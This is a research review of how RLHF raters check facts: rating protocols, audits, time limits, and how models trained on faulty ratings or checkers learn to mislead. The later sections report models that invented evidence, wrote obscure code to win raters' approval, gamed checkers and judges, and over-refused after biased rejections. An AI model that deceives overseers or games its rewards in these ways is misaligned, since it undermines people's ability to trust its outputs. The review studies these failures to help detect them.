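In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that searched the web and supported its answers with quotations. Nakano and colleagues (2021) had raters compare two answers and mark how well the quotations supported each claim. Raters did not have to do their own research, and 90% of the time they could skip everything except the final comparison. In a separate, shorter set of instructions, the team told raters to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them and warned of "subtly incorrect or fabricated information".

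Ouyang and colleagues (2022) told the raters who labelled training data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to put helpfulness above truthfulness (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They reversed the order for the final evaluations. In the instructions they published for those evaluations, they defined truthfulness but did not tell raters to look anything up. They also told raters to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. A rater could therefore notice an error and still rank the answer first while following the instructions.

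Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, although clicking them would have shown this.

Menick and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave raters one quotation with each answer from the model GopherCite (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

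*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent project at Skywork AI, had the strictest rules. Raters had to use a search engine for any task that involved checking facts, and for code they had to have a language model run the program. They could consult AI assistants but could not leave the verdict entirely to them.

| Project | What raters did | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
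| Nakano and colleagues, main instructions | Compared two answers | Against supplied quotations, mostly optional |
| Nakano and colleagues, short instructions | Compared two answers | With a search engine, for claims that weren't obvious |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training data | Ranked four to nine answers | Truthfulness second to helpfulness |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Rated and ranked answers | Truthfulness first, but no instruction to look things up |
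| Bai and colleagues | Chose one of two replies | Not expected |
| Menick and colleagues | Judged two answers, then chose one | Against one supplied quotation |
| Liu and colleagues | Chose one of two answers | Required, with a search engine |

Developers have long since replaced the models trained in the 2021 and 2022 projects, so the projects' instructions are out of date. They still show that the strictness of fact-checking depended on what each team wanted the ratings for, rather than rising or falling steadily over time.

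### One overall score or separate questions

A rater who gives a single overall score can weigh an error against good writing and leave no record of having seen it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions. He points out that a rater who must ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. For factual matters, he suggests asking raters what they think is true given what they know.

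Separate questions help raters detect factual errors only if one of the questions is about accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues show a rating page on which raters gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for faults such as violent content, harmful advice and failure to follow the instruction. None of the questions shown was about false statements, although the team changed its questions during the project.

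An extra box takes only a few seconds to tick, but a rater can tick it without checking anything. Ratings on different questions can also influence one another. For example, crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues rated misplaced replies as less factual.

### One answer or several

When a rater compares two answers, the verdict no longer depends on the rater's criterion, and the comparison can also expose an error. If one answer gives a date as 1911 and the other as 1912, the rater knows what to look up. But two answers from the same model may share a mistake, which comparing them won't reveal.

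Comparisons also produce a lot of data, because ranking n answers gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A rater who ranks nine answers for Ouyang and colleagues produces 36 pairs. But the rater has to read all nine answers, and someone in a hurry will read each one less carefully.

Bai and colleagues let workers say how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, and discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. The discarded pairs may have included some with two equally bad replies. Menick and colleagues could tell when raters found both answers bad, because raters judged each one separately before choosing between them.

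### Whole answers, marked passages and single claims

A rater can mark the passages that are wrong instead of judging the whole answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers do this for short answers, with source passages supplied, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They also had to mark the source sentences that contained the missing information, which gave them a reason to look for omissions.

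Marking errors took workers about four times as long per answer as comparing answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but workers compared four answers to each question and marked errors in only one. The marking time may include time spent writing a corrected version.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, report a smaller difference. Four annotators compared pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and chose reasons from a checklist. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a simple choice. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the simple choice was already slow because the questions were hard and the answers long.

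The annotators marked about ten passages per pair and gave nearly four reasons for each. If they did all of this in the extra 36 seconds, they spent about three and a half seconds on each passage. More likely, they marked passages while reading and spent less time deliberating afterwards. The 9% increase would not apply to quick ratings, because adding 36 seconds to the 47-second choices in He and colleagues' study would make them 77% longer.

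The experiment also provides little evidence about error detection. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to "briefly skim" the source document. Only three of the 19 listed reasons for disliking a passage concerned accuracy or sourcing, so a highlighted passage may be true but wordy.

A rater can also judge claims one at a time. For FActScore (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues split AI-written biographies into short statements, each containing a single fact, and had freelancers check them against Wikipedia. The score is

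number of supported claims / number of claims

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so rating whole sentences would often have hidden which facts were supported. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, roughly 20 times the cost of a 47-second choice at $15 an hour.

The clearest example of a detailed protocol changing the result comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues re-examined translation systems that crowdworkers had already ranked using overall scores. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked each error and classified it by type and severity. A formula then converted the errors into a score, usually counting a major error five times as much as a minor one. The new ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers' and clearly placed human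 translations above machine ones. The professionals were also more skilled than the crowdworkers, so error marking may explain only part of the difference.

### Sources and tools

A supplied quotation saves raters a search, and they seem to read it. Menick and colleagues tested whether they do by pairing reference answers from a question-answering dataset with different pieces of evidence.

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Judged plausible and supported |
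|---|---|
| Paragraph chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the right article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the right article | 3.5% |

Raters rarely accepted an answer just because a quotation appeared beneath it. However, a random sentence is easy to reject, and a quotation that nearly supports a false claim would be a harder test. Raters also rejected about one in six reference answers (top row), even when shown evidence that an earlier annotator had considered sufficient.

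A rater who checks only the quotation will accept errors in the source. On a test built around common misconceptions, GopherCite's answers often counted as supported but rarely as truthful. Menick and colleagues explain that a document can support a false claim, for example if it describes a fictional world.

Raters who find their own sources can catch such errors, but this takes longer and depends on their search skills. Liu and colleagues tested how much tools help by having the same people label three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions. They then trained reward models on the labels and scored them on several benchmarks, where the starting model scored 71.0.

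| What raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the third is too large to be explained that way. The third gain shows that the full protocol produced more useful labels, but not how many more errors raters caught or whether search or AI assistance contributed more.

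To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models judge many answers as correct or incorrect before raters read them, so raters no longer had to consult an AI themselves. Irons and colleagues found that raters approved far more wrong answers when they relied on an AI's explanation, and seeing an AI's verdict could have a similar effect.

### Highlighting possible errors

Software can also direct raters to the parts of an answer that most need checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a trial of this idea by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals took part. Chakraborty is an executive at Accenture, which developed the tool.

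Participants had 70 hours to write two company profiles, using as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group saw a plain draft. Another saw possible errors in orange and a list, in blue, of items the prompt required but the draft lacked. A third group saw these plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or known sources.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | All highlights |
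|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | No significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | No significant difference | 61% |

People without highlights missed 31% more errors than people with them in the first task, and 10% more in the second.

Marking the text that was probably right seems to have added a lot of time with no visible benefit. Marking only the problems worked better, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a moderate slowdown. Even when the omissions were listed beneath the draft, people caught only about half of them, perhaps because they thought the rest were unimportant.

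The tool was hypothetical. The researchers produced the highlights with a mix of algorithms and human work, so the trial shows what fairly reliable highlights can do. They left some planted errors unhighlighted, but the article doesn't report a separate detection rate for these. That rate matters because people may stop checking unhighlighted text. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, students caught fewer wrong answers when key facts were highlighted.

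All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes the MIT researcher Renée Gosline, who takes this as a sign of overconfidence. The similar answers could also mean that highlights help people find errors in one draft without teaching them what to look for in the next.

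### Time caps and audits

A time cap affects a claim-by-claim protocol differently from an overall score. If an answer has 20 claims and the rater has time to check only ten, the rater either leaves the other ten blank or guesses. Blanks show which claims nobody checked, but if the project requires a verdict on every claim, it will record guesses as findings. The five-minute allowance for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam likewise let questions pass without a full check.

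Liu and colleagues' raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and each pair cost 10 to 70 cents. Ten seconds is too short for a search, so raters must have judged the quickest pairs without searching or relied on the AI's verdict.

Audits are supposed to show whether raters check their work. Ouyang and colleagues preferred raters who agreed with the researchers on at least about 75% of comparisons, and Menick and colleagues required 85%. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing instead of screening for agreement. They later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

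A rater can have a high agreement score and still be poor at detecting subtle errors. Suppose an audit has 100 pairs, and a subtle error decides the right choice in ten of them. A rater who goes entirely by appearance could miss all ten errors but get the other 90 pairs right and pass an 85% threshold. To detect this, the project would need to score those ten pairs separately, which it could do if it had seeded the errors. Coyne notes that labels supplied by the designers test whether raters agree with the designers. They test accuracy only if the designers have verified the answers.

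On questions with a fairly objective answer in Liu and colleagues' audit, people without AI tools agreed with the project's verified labels 81% of the time, and combinations of people and AI agreed 87% to 93% of the time. But raters with AI tools had produced those verified labels, which gave the combinations an advantage.

### Do detailed protocols cost more than they gain?

Detailed protocols produce new kinds of mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, workers did not have to check facts in a passage they had marked irrelevant, so a false statement there could go unrecorded. Splitting an answer into claims can remove the reasoning that connects them. Raters may also reject a true claim because the supplied source doesn't mention it.

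The results can look more precise than they are. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. They did not have to mark everything, so they could mark different passages without contradicting one another, and an unmarked passage is only weak evidence of correctness. FActScore's 58% also calls for caution, because Wei and colleagues' recheck of the same project's data suggested that about 23% of the freelancers' labels were wrong.

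Careful rating also produces less data. Liu and colleagues' team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, so the rest had to come from AI models and existing labels.

Many quick ratings can be as good as one careful rating, but adding quick raters makes the result worse when most of them judge an error incorrectly. If 11 quick raters make independent mistakes and each is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. But for a subtle error that each rater judges correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 25% of the time.

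The loss of volume is therefore a good reason to limit detailed checking to some answers, but not to drop it entirely. A project could use quick comparisons for tone and clarity, and pay for claim-by-claim checking on a random sample and on answers where a mistake would do harm.

### One answer under two protocols

Suppose a user asks who shared Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes with her and what she won the second one for. A model replies:

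> Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband, Pierre. When he died in 1906, she took over his post at the University of Paris, which earned her a second prize, in chemistry, in 1911, ten years after the first. It was for discovering radium and uranium.

The reply has four faults. Curie discovered polonium, not uranium. The prizes were eight years apart. Her university post did not earn her the second prize. The reply also leaves out Henri Becquerel, who shared the first.

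In one protocol, a rater has no sources and takes 47 seconds to choose between this reply and another. In the other, a rater checks each claim against a reliable biography and marks it as supported or not.

| Fault | Quick choice between two replies | Claim-by-claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium instead of polonium | Visible if the rater knows the answer or the other reply has it right | Visible in the source |
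| Ten years instead of eight | Visible to a rater who subtracts the dates | Visible in the source |
| The post earned her the prize | Visible to a rater who doubts the connection | Lost if the claims are split apart |
| Becquerel missing | Visible if the rater knows or the other reply names him | Not visible, because there is no claim to mark |

Someone might split the reply into eight claims: the 1903 prize, Pierre's share in it, his death, Marie Curie taking over his post, the 1911 prize, the ten-year gap, radium and uranium. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes four minutes and costs $1 at $15 an hour, compared with about 20 cents for the quick choice. Six of the eight claims are true, so the reply scores 75%. The two errors, uranium and the ten-year gap, count equally, although only uranium is relevant to the user's question.

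A further question about missing information, like the one Wu and colleagues used, would give the rater a reason to look for Becquerel in the biography. The rater would still have to read the reply as a whole to catch the false link between the post and the prize.

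## What models learn from hurried ratings

Some ratings will be wrong under any protocol. How much they harm a model trained on them depends partly on how many are wrong, but more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. The model has no pattern to learn if raters approve wrong answers at random, but if they tend to approve wrong answers that sound confident, the model can get more approval by sounding confident.

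### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Suppose careful raters would prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, but lapses of attention reverse one in five of their ratings at random. They then choose the right answer 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Given enough ratings, a reward model will still learn to score right answers higher.

Suppose hurried raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. An estimate from 100 ratings would usually fall within ten percentage points of 60%, and an estimate from 10,000 would usually fall within one point. Collecting more of these ratings would therefore make the reward model learn the wrong preference more precisely, without correcting it.

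Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions can push many raters' judgements in the same direction. Averaging won't remove such a shift, even when each rater works alone. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. The same reasoning would apply to a short time limit, since everyone on the project works under it.

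Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomly corrupting 25% of the ratings in a public dataset lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test only from 0.843 to 0.804. Systematic shifts, like those of a rater who is too generous to every answer, made almost no difference. Such a rater doesn't change the order of the answers, so a predictable error does harm only if it favours some kinds of answer over others.

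Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the answers.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
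| Rejected right answers in one common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Approved answers close to the right one | Stopped rising early |
| Approved any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising early |
| Approved any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The checker that accepted near misses was approving almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, which left the model little to learn from. A hurried rater who only checks that a number looks about right makes a similar mistake. In the "python" case, the model began writing code it couldn't run and inventing the output. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker approved very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring the checker's error rate before training would have given little warning.

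Random errors sometimes harm training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. In one, a model trained with 40% of the grader's verdicts reversed still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed at 30%. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a small loss in programming, where the best score fell from 0.892 when the checker misjudged 5% of right and 5% of wrong programs to 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of each. Each score comes from a single training run.

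These experiments put errors into computer programs. Applying the results to people assumes that a reward model passes on the patterns in people's ratings, as developers train it to do.

### The arithmetic of approval

Let q be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of right answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = q × a + (1 − q) × f

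Suppose half of the answers are correct (q = 0.5) and raters approve 85% of the correct ones (a = 0.85). Suppose they also approve 41% of the wrong ones (f = 0.41), as Wen and colleagues' readers did before one of their training runs. Raters then approve 63% of all answers.

The model could raise its approval rate by 12 points, to 75%, by answering correctly 27 points more often. It could also do so without becoming more accurate, by getting raters to approve its wrong answers 24 points more often, which is a slightly smaller change in this example.

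The balance depends on how often the model is wrong and how often raters notice its errors. The table holds a fixed at 0.85 and shows the change that would add one point of approval.

| Answers correct (q) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Extra correctness needed | Extra wrong approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 2.3 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 65% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 41% | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
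| 90% | 41% | 2.3 points | 10 points |

The more wrong answers raters approve (the higher f is), the less approval a model gains by being correct. At an f of 65%, even going from half right to always right would add only 10 points of approval. Persuasion raises approval most on hard questions, where the model is usually wrong, and little on easy ones.

The formula doesn't show which change is easier to learn. A model may easily adopt a confident tone but be unable to learn the missing facts, or the reverse. It can also gain approval by explaining right answers more clearly, which raises *a* and does no harm.

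The difference a − f also appears in a theory of how fast models learn from faulty verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a common training method that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that do better than average. If w is the share of wrong answers, then

rate of change of w = −η × (a − f) / σ × w² × (1 − w)²

where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When a is larger than f, the share of wrong answers shrinks. When the two are equal, the model gets no guidance, and when f is larger, training makes the model worse. With the numbers above, raising f from 41% to 65% would make learning about half as fast.

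Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how quickly a model improves but not how well it eventually performs. They tested the theory on Python problems by reversing verdicts at random, and learning did reverse at about the point where a equals f. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong approvals did more damage than wrong rejections in these tests. With a − f at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong approvals, 16.0 when most were wrong rejections and 20.8 with no errors.

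The theory is reassuring only if a and f don't depend on what the model writes. A model that learns to make its wrong answers more convincing raises f as it trains, and f could rise above a.

### An experiment with real raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on people. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, using three different rewards:

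- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same kind of reading task.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on about 39,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming:** a reward for passing the two easiest of the tests that came with each problem.

Researchers in one study had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a reward that imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The reward, based on two tests, correlated 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A program's true correctness correlated only 0.49 with those verdicts.

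The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues had dropped ten readers and ten programmers during practice, including people who simply agreed with the model or appeared to paste ChatGPT's verdicts, so the remaining raters were probably more careful than average.

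| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that were mistaken | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

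These figures also suggest that a = 0.85 is too high for the reading task. If half of the original model's answers were right, the error rates imply that readers approved only about 55% to 65% of the right ones. At those rates, a 12-point rise in approval would require correctness to rise by more than 60 points, but it could rise by at most 50.

The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

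Training changed the models' answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version supported wrong answers with plausible statistics and well-chosen quotations, and its arguments consistently favored one option. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters found it hard to follow and relied on tests instead. Its wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. One passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

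### How much the hurry mattered

Neither this experiment nor Kirchner and colleagues' study of maths solutions can show how many wrong approvals came from time pressure, because nobody judged the same outputs without a limit. The experiment is also weak evidence about training on hurried ratings, because the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit. Wrong approvals rose by 24.1 points with that reward and by 23.5 points with the one based on Chatbot Arena, whose voters typically spend about a minute, so hurried ratings were evidently not necessary for the increase. The programming reward did not come from ratings, although it imitated a rater who stops after two easy tests.

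Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they rewarded the models only for being correct, then had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Wrong approvals increased much less than with the original rewards. Readers often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, while programmers' confidence matched actual correctness better than before.

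This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. But rewarding correctness doesn't guarantee that people can spot the remaining errors. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, it made maths solutions harder to judge.

### A reading model without the story

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the model was given only about the first 480 tokens of passages that average 5,000 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare these extracts with the full passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the extracts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

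The original model answered two-option questions correctly about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

The set-up gave the model little chance to raise q in the formula. A model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by making its answers more convincing, whether they are right or wrong.

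Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance rather than falling as the reward rose, as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't improve, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original set-up.

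Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters often can't check a whole document either. That is true of many rating tasks, but they don't mention these restrictions in the paper, and a developer would normally let the model read the passage it is answering questions about. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when a model can't find the truth and its grader can't check the answer than of what RLHF usually does.

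The critique by Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it doesn't show how often people would approve the corrected model's mistakes. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest were complete. A cap on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

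Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Hosking and colleagues found early signs that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive. The incentive to mislead is especially strong when the reward is for persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model earned rewards for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, its invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The listener was another program, so the result shows what such a reward encourages, but not whether people would believe the claims.

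### Automatic checks in place of raters

For maths and programming, many developers now use rewards that don't depend on a rater's impression. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models, which have published weights and work through a problem before answering, rely on this method. Developers are extending it to medicine, science and writing by having AI judges score answers against lists of criteria.

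People still supply some of the data, though only a tiny share in Liu and colleagues' project. Developers of commercial chatbots seldom publish this figure, so it is unclear how much of the chatbots' training still depends on quick human judgements.

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks, but they make other mistakes. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which wastes training but doesn't reward false answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. These had often been rejected because the model used a different format or notation.

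Like hurried raters, tests for code more often err by approving wrong programs. An AI attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. But models don't exploit every gap. In one study in the survey, weak tests inflated a model's training score by about eight points without affecting its accuracy on new problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends mainly on whether the model can find an error in the checker and trigger it repeatedly.

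Checking only the final answer also misses faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) found that 8.9% of the answers an image-and-text model gave during one pass through its training data reached the expected result through faulty reasoning, so a standard answer check would have rewarded them.

Hard problems make these errors more common among approved answers. If the model is right with probability α and the checker approves a wrong answer with probability ε, and it never rejects a right one, then

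share of approved answers that are wrong = (1 − α) × ε / [α + (1 − α) × ε]

If raters approve every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of approved answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, but 71% are wrong when it is right only 2% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in maths problems. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more often human reviewers found that the answer had been wrongly approved, with the share rising from 28% to 49%. AI judges underestimated how often this happened.

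### Blind spots in AI judges

AI judges, like hurried people, tend to approve too much. Gupta and Joshi report that on one maths test, a judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers, while a program that compared final answers approved none. Some judges accept a single colon as an answer. In one training run, the judge rewarded the opening "Thought Process:", so 94% of the model's outputs became just those words.

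People notice those failures easily, but a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks. A model trained against its own judgements learned to produce errors that judges from other model families also accepted. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of these errors.

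Zhou found that the judge approved about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, compared with 72% when it was shown the answer and told to rework the problem. Committing first resembles having people answer before they see an AI's recommendation, and it should help most when the judge can solve the problem itself.

Adding more judges may help little if they make similar mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that the mistakes of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth only about two independent votes. Judges can also become less effective as the models they grade improve. In another study, the detection rate of a judge without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% when it graded stronger models. Testing a judge on older models' answers may therefore be a poor way to predict how well it will grade newer ones.

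A judge's effort can also decline during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models argued before an AI judge, whose written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also do lasting harm if the rejections are concentrated on one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge approved a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question only. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model refused 98% of new questions of that kind. The model had retained the capitals, since it got 94% right when Yue and Vance blocked it from saying "I don't know". The problem didn't show in the model's overall accuracy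 or refusal rate, so a developer would have had to examine that category separately to find it.
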